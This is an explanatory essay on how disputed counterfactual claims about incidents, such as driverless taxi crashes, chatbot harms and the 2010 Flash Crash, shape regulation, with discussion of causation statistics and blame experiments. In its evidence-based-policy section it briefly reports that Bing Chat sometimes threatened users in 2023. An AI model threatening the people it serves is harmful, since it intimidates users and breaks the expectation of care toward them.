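# How disputed claims about what would have happened shape the regulation of AI incidents

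## What a counterfactual claim about an incident says

An incident is an event in which an automated or AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. After a serious incident, people usually argue about what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. They may ask whether a human taxi driver would have braked in time, whether a teenager who confided in a chatbot would otherwise still be alive, or whether the market would have fallen without automated trading. An answer to such a question is a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened if one thing about the incident had been different.

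Much regulation rests on counterfactual claims. A court that awards damages for a crash has normally accepted that the crash would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Legislators who respond to a focusing event (a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the policy agenda) write rules to address what they believe caused it. Two federal agencies matter most on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator. It writes vehicle safety rules, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It determines probable causes and recommends changes but, as *NTSB Investigation Process* explains, does not assign blame.

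### One crash, three choices

Suppose a driverless taxi passes a concert hall at 34 mph (15 metres per second) while the audience is leaving. A woman steps out from behind a parked van, 20 metres ahead. The taxi travels 7.5 metres in the half second before its brakes come on. Hard braking slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so over the remaining 12.5 metres the taxi slows to 16 mph. It hits her at that speed and breaks her leg.

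The operator argues that a human driver would have done worse. If an attentive driver had taken one second to react after the woman stepped out, the taxi would have travelled 15 metres before it began to slow, and it would have hit her at 28 mph. On these assumptions, the automation made her injury less severe.

Her lawyer accepts the comparison with an attentive driver but starts it ten seconds earlier, when the crowd came into view. The lawyer argues that an attentive driver would have slowed to 20 mph on seeing the crowd. At that speed, with the same one-second delay, a car stops in about 15 metres, and the woman would not have been hurt. By this comparison, the automation caused her broken leg.

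The two sides disagree about the starting point, the moment when the imagined course of events departs from the real one. They agree on every recorded fact, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. A late starting point limits the comparison to reaction times, which favours the machine, while an early one also includes judgement about where to slow down.

The claim also needs a baseline, meaning what would have taken the system's place. Suppose the comparison keeps the lawyer's early start, but the human driver is looking at a phone. That driver neither slows for the crowd nor brakes for the woman, and hits her at 34 mph. Any average over real human drivers includes people like this. No crash reconstruction can settle whether a machine should have to beat the average driver or the attentive one, because that is a question about standards. The baseline could also be that the passenger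 took the train, in which case there would have been no taxi in the street.

Anyone making a counterfactual claim also has to choose what to change. If the taxi and its software stay the same but the illegally parked van is removed, the taxi's sensors detect the woman on the pavement from 40 metres away, and the taxi needs less than 24 metres to stop. This choice attributes the crash to a failure of parking enforcement.

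Disputes over the baseline are the hardest to settle with evidence. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than some default, or baseline, and people may disagree about the default. In one of their examples, a patient dies after software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but overlooks some operable tumours, misses the patient's tumour. The family compares this with what a human reader would have found. The hospital may grant that a human would probably have caught the tumour, but reply that using the software was the best policy available, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. More evidence about the scan would not settle this disagreement. Judges may also treat human and automated drivers differently. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous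 Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances.

### But-for causes

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as directing courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The opinion gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, where both failures are but-for causes. In the crash outside the concert hall, the van, the taxi's speed, the woman's step into the road and the passenger's decision to order a taxi are all but-for causes. The test admits far more causes than anyone would want to regulate, so courts also require a proximate cause, one closely enough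 related to the injury.

Software makes it possible to run the test as something like an experiment. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a self-driving car that entered a junction without the right of way because it had detected a right-turn signal on another car, which then drove straight on. Its movements were equally consistent with a careful driver relying on the signal and with a reckless one. The researchers built a tool to check what the car's decision-making code would have done in other circumstances, such as whether a different turn signal would have kept the car stationary. This requires access to the code, and it can't be done with a human driver, who can only testify about what he would have done.

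The but-for test can also miss a cause that almost everyone would recognise. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Without the bomb the refugees would still have died, so the bomb is not a but-for cause of their deaths. The remedy, from Halpern's earlier work, is to hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing the factor in question. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bomb, the refugees live. "It would have happened anyway" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds when the other cause never took effect.

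### From rates to a single case

After a crash, investigators can work from logs and skid marks. After a cancer that follows years of exposure to a chemical, or a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot, there is often nothing so direct, and people turn to how frequently the harm occurs with the suspected factor and without it. What connects those rates to one person is the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that a harm which occurred would not have occurred without the factor blamed for it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, work out when one can calculate it. Write p1 for the risk with the system and p0 for the risk without it. Then, on two assumptions,

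PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

If 3 in 100,000 users of a system come to harm, compared with 2 in 100,000 comparable non-users, PN is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. Two of every three harmed users would have come to harm anyway, and nobody can tell which two. In any single case, the system probably made no difference, even though it raises the risk by half. But if it has 100 million users, it causes 1,000 additional harms. The same figures could therefore justify both a court ruling against a family and a regulator intervening.

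Civil courts require proof on the balance of probabilities, which *Causality and Association* (2007) also calls the "51% rule". The probability of necessity (PN) reaches one half when the risk with the system is double the risk without it, and some courts require such a doubling. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a federal court in California that required it before accepting that breast implants had caused a particular plaintiff's cancer.

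The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that users and non-users don't differ in other ways that affect the harm. If lonely people are more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to hurt themselves, some of the gap between 3 and 2 is due to loneliness. The formula also assumes that the system never prevents a harm that would otherwise occur.

Confounding can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug that relieves symptoms. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, and the formula gives a PN of 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, against 28 of every 1,000 who declined it. In a group of 1,000 takers and 1,000 decliners, the trial's rate implies 28 deaths if nobody had used the drug. The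 decliners alone account for all 28, so none of the takers would have died without the drug. Two of them did die, and for those two, PN is 100%. The patients who would have died without the drug had all declined it, so the death rate among takers was low even though the drug caused every death among them. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived, but for any product that people choose for themselves, a trial on everyone may be a poor guide to what caused the deaths of those who chose it.

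Without the assumption that the system never prevents harm, the formula gives only a minimum for PN. If there are 3 harms per 100,000 with the system and 2 without it, PN can be anywhere from one third to one. It would be one if the system saved both of the people who would otherwise have been harmed, and harmed three others. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) concludes that, in general, population data can at best give a range for PN. If there is no confounding, a doubling of risk is therefore good evidence that the factor more likely than not caused the harm, but a smaller increase does not show that it probably didn't. *Causality and Association* mentions two further complications. Some exposures bring forward a harm that would have happened later anyway, which biases the comparison in the defendant's favour. On the other hand, the measured risk is only an estimate, and some would require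 the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to exceed a doubling, which is very hard to meet for a new system with only a handful of incidents.

The figure of one third assumes that hidden facts about each user already determine whether they would be harmed without the system. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) ask what follows if some outcomes are a matter of chance even given every cause. In their model, if there are no hidden causes, removing the system means drawing the outcome afresh. With a background risk of 2 in 100,000, the new outcome is harmless 99,998 times out of 100,000, so PN is almost one, from the same rates that gave one third. Without extra assumptions about the mechanism, PN can still lie anywhere from one third to one. Giving one third as the chance that a product killed somebody therefore relies on an assumption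 about how such deaths come about, which the rates alone cannot justify.

### A system that saves lives and takes them

Suppose instead that the system is safer than what it replaces, and deaths fall from 10 to 2 per billion miles. The formula gives (2 − 10) / 2 = −4, which can't be a probability. It fails because it assumes that the system never prevents a death, and this one does. The bounds that Tian and Pearl derive without that assumption run from 0 to 1, so we can't tell from the rates whether the system caused the two remaining deaths. It may have prevented eight of the ten deaths, while the other two would have happened with any driver. Or it may have prevented all ten and then killed two people whom a human driver would not have hit. Either way, it saves a net eight lives per billion miles. A system can save lives overall and still have caused a particular death, so proving one claim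 does not refute the other. To learn whether the system caused the two deaths, someone has to examine the two crashes.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that what would have happened otherwise should matter to more people than the bereaved. They describe a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die, so 20% die overall. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The death rates are equal, but half of those killed by the drastic treatment, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without it. Doctors prefer the mild treatment. The paper proposes giving extra weight to harm, measured against a chosen default action, so that automated systems choose the mild treatment too.

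In *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply with almost the same title, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, and that choosing by this kind of harm can lead in a circle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis trials, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. With a simple scoring of the outcomes, all three options have the same average, and ranking by averages cannot lead in a circle. A regulator who approved each version of a driving system by comparing it only with the previous version could end up in the same kind of circle. Average outcomes seem the safer guide for deciding whether to allow a system on the road, but they are little help in deciding who owes compensation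 for a death, because that dispute is about one person.

### When a rule tracks risk

A rule tracks risk if it addresses an established, recurring cause and its burden is in proportion to the expected harm. Suppose the city with the concert hall responds to the woman's injury by banning driverless taxis. The ban presupposes the lawyer's claim that an attentive driver would have slowed for the crowd. That may well be right, but to establish the cause, the council would need evidence of how attentive drivers behave there and a reason for using them as the baseline.

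The next question is whether the cause is likely to recur. One driver's lapse is confined to that driver, whereas a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. Even so, a count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the number of miles, users or trades over which they were counted, and a much-repeated story can make a rare event seem common (an availability cascade). NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes a similar approach, in which the agency assesses the relative frequency and potential severity of possible defects.

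The ban looks worst on proportionality. A requirement to slow down near crowds would delay passengers by a few seconds. If the taxis do cut deaths from 10 to 2 per billion miles, banning them causes eight more deaths for every billion miles that people drive instead.

Revising a rule as data arrive matters most when a regulator has to act early, either because the company still holds the logs or because another crash could be far worse. An emergency order made on suspicion may be reasonable even though nobody has established the cause yet. But it will come to match the actual risk only if someone collects the missing data and the regulator is then willing to narrow or lift the order.

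## Why single events move policy: the theories and the experiments

Governments often write rules soon after a disaster, when public attention is highest and the facts are still in dispute. Critics argue that a vivid event makes people overestimate a risk, so officials spend heavily on a small problem. Defenders reply that governments neglect many serious problems until a disaster, which may be the only chance to fix them. Both sides need to explain how one event can change what millions of people believe.

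### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for someone who has no time to look up accident statistics, but a single memorable case can distort the estimate. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that the shortcut has much larger effects when people also rely on one another's judgments.

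An availability cascade combines two processes. The first is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a matter adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. Suppose a man living near a chemical dump hears that a neighbour's child is ill and says the dump must be responsible. A second resident has no evidence of her own, but she believes him and repeats the claim. A third has mild doubts but drops them because two people already agree. When the twentieth resident hears the story, nineteen people seem to have reached the same conclusion, but their only evidence is one sick child. Nobody has behaved unreasonably, because they all had little information and relied on what their neighbours seemed to know.

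In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. A resident who doubts the story keeps quiet at the public meeting because she doesn't want to seem indifferent to sick children. The two processes reinforce each other, since anyone who hears no doubts at the meeting may conclude that nobody has any.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades by directing attention to a particular case and offering an interpretation of it. They may work for a charity, a company, a newspaper or the government, and their motives may be selfish or altruistic. Environmental groups publicise nuclear accidents to win tighter regulation, while businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise cases with enormous punitive damages. In 2026 some advocates planned to make similar use of an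 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems.

Their main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built on or near the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, frightening stories spread about burnt children and black sludge. Tests found carcinogens in basements near the dump, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a local resident, went door to door to organise protests, urged residents to report every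 possible symptom, and later helped take a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

In 1978 the state's governor, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. People who questioned the alarm were accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 a study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents reached the press before other scientists had reviewed it. Residents then took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years on abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The chromosome study turned out to be flawed. An EPA study of 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater found no evidence of contamination, and follow-up studies found no abnormal health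 trends among the residents.

Love Canal shows that alarm can keep growing while the evidence for it gets weaker. That doesn't show that Superfund was a mistake, because the law covers abandoned dumps throughout the country, and the good health of residents near one dump is weak evidence that the others are safe. The EPA had also started drafting such a law before the story broke, so without Love Canal, Congress might have passed something similar a few years later, perhaps with less money or different priorities.

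Kuran and Sunstein propose better insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules. They also want a public website with scientific information about risks, so that people depend less on what others seem to believe, and they defend peer review and cost-benefit analysis. A government that stops responding to minor scares can spend more on serious dangers, so the reforms could save lives as well as money, and Kuran and Sunstein do not regard them as a programme for less regulation.

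Their own example gives some reason to doubt that the website would work. The local health department gave residents study results without explaining what the numbers meant, and one mother who looked at them began crying hysterically. In 1980 an expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and this made no noticeable difference either. Insulating officials from public pressure might have helped more, since the state's health commissioner declared an emergency in response to the outcry, but it would also let officials ignore warnings that are true.

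### Neglect of probability

Better statistics help only if people take them into account. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments in which people did not. In one, participants said how much they would pay to eliminate a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The amount did not vary, though the risk varied tenfold. In the other, participants said how much they would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. The amount was no different for a 1% chance of a shock than for a certain one.

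Neglecting probability is a different mistake from overestimating how often something happens. The true figure can reassure someone who wrongly believes that driverless taxis injure a pedestrian every day, but not someone who already knows the figure and would be just as frightened if it were a tenth as high. Because that second person would support the same rule at either rate, the rule's popularity among such people gives a regulator almost no evidence about whether its burden is proportionate to the expected harm.

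However, the experiments do not establish that people spend too much. People who would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and also $50 to remove a risk of 1 in a million, may be paying too much for the smaller risk or too little for the larger one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser expect overreaction because frightening risks come easily to mind, and because other people usually impose them, which adds indignation to the fear. They believe that governments neglect probability too. This is plausible for legislators who answer to frightened voters, but an agency that must publish a cost-benefit analysis at least has to state the probability.

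### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 to help explain why some problems suddenly gain the government's attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory that problems, possible solutions and political conditions develop in separate streams. Policy can change when somebody joins the three, and a disaster may give them the chance to do so. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He narrowed the definition to events that are sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

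In this account, a disaster can break a deadlock. Congress had argued for years over oil spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 only after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Tankers had been no safer the year before. A defender of regulating after disasters would say that the mistake was the years of inaction, which the spill helped to correct. The critics' evidence from Love Canal does not refute this argument, because it concerns a risk that may never have been serious.

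Many disasters don't change policy, and Birkland refers to "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much influence one will have. School shootings attract enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to advocates, who dominate debates on highly divisive issues with their own accounts of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that a single event is seldom enough, and that opportunities for change come as experience with a problem accumulates. A new law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, because many such laws just add money to existing programmes without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

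Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) criticises his own earlier theory. That theory suggested that focusing events lead governments to learn about the "real" problems behind them, a view he now calls "at best incomplete". A large event becomes a symbol, and people on every side give it the meaning that suits their goals. Advocates often argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the government had adopted the policy they favour. This is a counterfactual claim, and the people making it may have chosen the policy long before the disaster. A campaigner who has spent years demanding a human safety driver in every automated taxi is likely to blame the next crash on the lack of one. Opponents try to slow the process until the alarm has faded and people start to notice the costs.

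People can draw different lessons from the same event. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident revived debates about nuclear power in Japan, Europe and the United States, and countries reached different conclusions.

Birkland's definition also excludes harms that build up slowly. Officials usually learn of these harms through statistics, so a product that slightly injures thousands of people over several years may get less attention than one that kills a single person in the street. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 does not meet the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and it was not confined to one place.

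*Policy Shock* (Balleisen et al., 2017) examines how industrialised democracies responded to major crises, using ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments disguised inaction with cosmetic measures, while others tightened standards, strengthened incentives, required more transparency or reorganised their institutions. Crises often brought out new evidence, which then shaped the reforms. The range of responses counts against any general claim that crises produce overreaction or that they produce learning. Ten cases are too few to show how often either happens.

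The book recommends standing agencies of experts who investigate the causes of crises and suggest reforms, as the NTSB already does for American transport accidents. Kuran and Sunstein want to help officials resist public pressure, whereas a standing investigator could use that pressure if it produced a reliable finding while people still cared about the answer, but a careful investigation takes time.

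### Waiting for evidence

One way to avoid another Love Canal would be to demand strong evidence before regulating. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future risks from advanced AI, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers have argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting a policy that commits them heavily. There is a good case for this, because a strict rule aimed at the wrong cause costs money, may keep a useful product off the market, and can be hard to repeal.

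Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to publish. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened them. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the decisions that led to the problem. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers internally, because an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court. If a regulator has to prove a danger exists before it can make companies keep and share records, the proof may never exist.

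Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

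Much of this is compatible with Kuran and Sunstein, who also want better information and mainly object to expensive responses to minor risks. The disagreement is harder to resolve for disasters that have not happened yet, because a regulator who waits for a record of harm will act too late to prevent the first disaster of its kind. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

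Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process rules. They consider the harm from requiring a few companies to register unnecessarily "practically negligible". That seems right if registering only means filling in a form, but an independent assessment that delays a product by six months is closer to a temporary ban. Incident reports can also cause a scare themselves if nobody publishes figures alongside them showing how much the systems are used.

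Both sides argue from hand-picked historical examples. Love Canal was, as far as anyone has shown, a false alarm. Casper and colleagues discuss tobacco and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay action on real dangers. A fairer test would take all the alarms from some period, true or false, and compare the harm from acting early with the harm from waiting. Without that comparison, regulators cannot learn from history how much evidence to demand. That amount also depends on the rule, because a reporting duty is much less burdensome than a ban if the alarm turns out to be false.

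### Blame for a driverless car

Who gets blamed for a crash involving both a machine and a person largely determines whether the public demands better software or better drivers. Psychologists and legal scholars study how people assign blame using vignettes, or short fictional accounts. Typically, different people read versions that are identical except for who or what was driving.

Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich split 967 judges between two experiments. In the first, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. Some read that glare from a mirrored building had fooled a human driver, and others that it had fooled the sensors of a fully self-driving taxi. Both groups also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates. On average, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi, compared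 with 43% to the human driver. The difference could decide whether she received any money, because in these states a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. Among judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67% assigned it at least half of the fault, while 51% of the others assigned that much to the human driver.

The size of the gap depended on which human driver the taxi was compared with. In Minnesota and Texas, where the driver had a name, judges assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. They assigned the self-driving taxi 52%, which was significantly more than either man but not significantly different from Bonnie. A study that compared the taxi only with Bonnie might have found no bias against machines.

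In the second experiment, 436 other judges, including some from federal, New York and Canadian courts, only had to set damages for pain and suffering, because the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, for identical injuries. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so some very large awards account for much of the gap between the averages. Judges were also less likely to award nothing against the self-driving taxi (6%) than against the human-driven one (13%). The overall effect remained statistically significant in an analysis that gave less weight to extreme awards, although 97 of the judges had not named a figure.

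The judges' view of fault is easier to defend than their awards. A judge might reasonably expect more of a machine, or think that engineers who had time to test for glare are more to blame than a driver who had only a moment to react. But an injury is equally painful whatever caused it. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have pictured the self-driving taxi hitting the woman at a higher speed, because it didn't brake, or may have used the award to punish the company.

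Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University tested whether people hold machines to a higher standard in every situation (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2023). They gave 206 people in the UK six traffic scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident that caused injuries. Half read that the driver was an experienced human with an impeccable safety record, and the other half read that it was a computer system with an equally impeccable record. Participants blamed the computer more than the human in five of the six scenarios. Across the scenarios, they blamed the computer more only after an accident, not after a near miss.

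The exception was a scenario in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, where people blamed the human driver more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human to anticipate that passengers leaving a bus may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster to sudden events. They tested this on another 200 people by varying the warning. In one version, a pedestrian faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. People blamed the human more when the warning was clear and the machine more when it was weak. The effect was small but statistically significant.

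This finding complicates the lawsuit of the woman hit outside the concert hall. A crowd leaving a concert is a clear warning, and her lawyer's argument depends on what an attentive human driver would have done in response. But if people expect foresight mainly from humans, they may be less likely to find fault when a driverless taxi fails to anticipate the danger.

Three newer experiments by the Cardiff group looked at manoeuvres that need some discretion, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how acute the situation was.

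People can blame an automated car even for a crash that someone else caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which another car was clearly at fault. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those using the automated system blamed the system, perhaps because the automation stood out. Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research finding that when something violates expectations, people readily think about what someone could have done differently, and that this affects whom they blame.

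People partly blame governments for crashes involving automated vehicles. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a 2020 study by Elin Pöllänen and colleagues, 396 people divided blame for collisions with pedestrians among five parties. When the vehicle was fully automated, they blamed its user little and its manufacturer and the government a great deal. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Officials who expect this have a motive to act after a bad crash, whether or not they know what caused it. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people still hold occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents, because they expect occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

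### When a human and a machine share the driving

Many cars on the road divide the driving between a person and a machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to intervene if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In some vignettes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed the second driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

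In other vignettes, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. Both had made a mistake, but people blamed the human more. The presence of a human seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. As the main driver, the machine scored 68 out of 100 for blame when the second driver was also a machine, but 57 when the second driver was a human, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

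The extra blame for the human varied a good deal across the five studies:

| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

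Every study found an effect in the same direction, so it is probably real. But the fifth study, which had by far the largest and most representative sample, found the smallest gap, so the early figures of about 17 points are a poor guide to what the American public would think.

It is also unclear why people are more lenient towards the machine. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable does not seem to explain the leniency.

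Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to faulty automation. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, they note, the press focused on the distracted safety driver, although the software had also failed to brake in time. If juries think the same way, manufacturers will have less reason to improve their products, so the researchers suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. They see a precedent before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed crashes on bad driving. Their concern would hold even if people blamed drivers only slightly more than software, because a rule aimed only at drivers would leave any fault in the software uncorrected.

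The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of semi-automated cars that found the opposite, with people blaming the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. Differences between the vignettes may explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that in this study either the human or the system was solely responsible for the crash, whereas in the vignettes that produced leniency towards the machine both had made a mistake. The study also described the system's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness", which readers may not regard as equally serious.

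### From vignettes to real agencies

The vignettes in these experiments state the facts, such as that glare interfered with the sensors or that the second driver should have swerved, so readers only have to decide who is to blame. After a real crash, the parties often dispute these facts, and the company may hold the logs that could settle the dispute. The experiments can therefore show how people judge agreed facts, but not how an agency establishes the facts or what it does when it can't.

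Participants also give their answers alone, usually within minutes. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory, emotional details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders all influence what people think about a crash. An experiment on isolated individuals leaves out these influences, which can produce an availability cascade. A three-point gap in private opinion could disappear in public debate or lead to a national campaign.

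Regulators have advantages that the participants lacked. They employ engineers, have to apply legal tests, and can compare a crash with hundreds of others and with the miles driven. Even the judges had only a short summary, with no defence lawyer to tell them about the crashes that automation prevents. Each judge saw one version of the case, so none could notice that they would have treated the other differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that the bias may fade as the technology becomes familiar.

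None of these experiments measured the pressure that politicians put on agencies. An agency's engineers might conclude that a crash was a freak event and still have to open an investigation because legislators are demanding one.

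## Trading failures, 2010 to 2015: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators had to respond before anyone could explain why. Over the next decade, investigators and economists attributed this "Flash Crash" to a mutual fund company, high-frequency traders, broken links between markets and a trader in west London. By contrast, hardly anyone disputed why the broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

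Two federal agencies regulate most American trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The Flash Crash involved both markets.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous that day. Greece seemed close to default, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 3% during the morning.

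At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified by journalists as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, and the company was selling them to protect its shareholdings against a fall. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official description of the program, which aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time".

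The decline became much steeper at about 2:41, and the E-mini lost roughly 5% in a few minutes. By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy it had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, recount that the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. These prices came from "stub quotes", which dealers set absurdly high or low and posted only because they had to quote some price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from 2:40 prices, and the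 exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### The $4 billion sell order

Staff from the two agencies released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. After studying trading records and interviewing traders, they concluded that the mutual fund company's order had set off the crash in an already fragile market. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to mean there was "no one culprit".

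The staff's explanation supports the claim that the crash would not have happened without the order. It also supports the claim that the crash would not have happened if the company had sold more slowly, and the staff could compare this second claim with a real case. Within the previous year, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time, without causing a crash. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes. Because the program tied its sales to trading volume, it also sold faster whenever other firms traded more.

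CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected immediately. The order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. The company that placed the order sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

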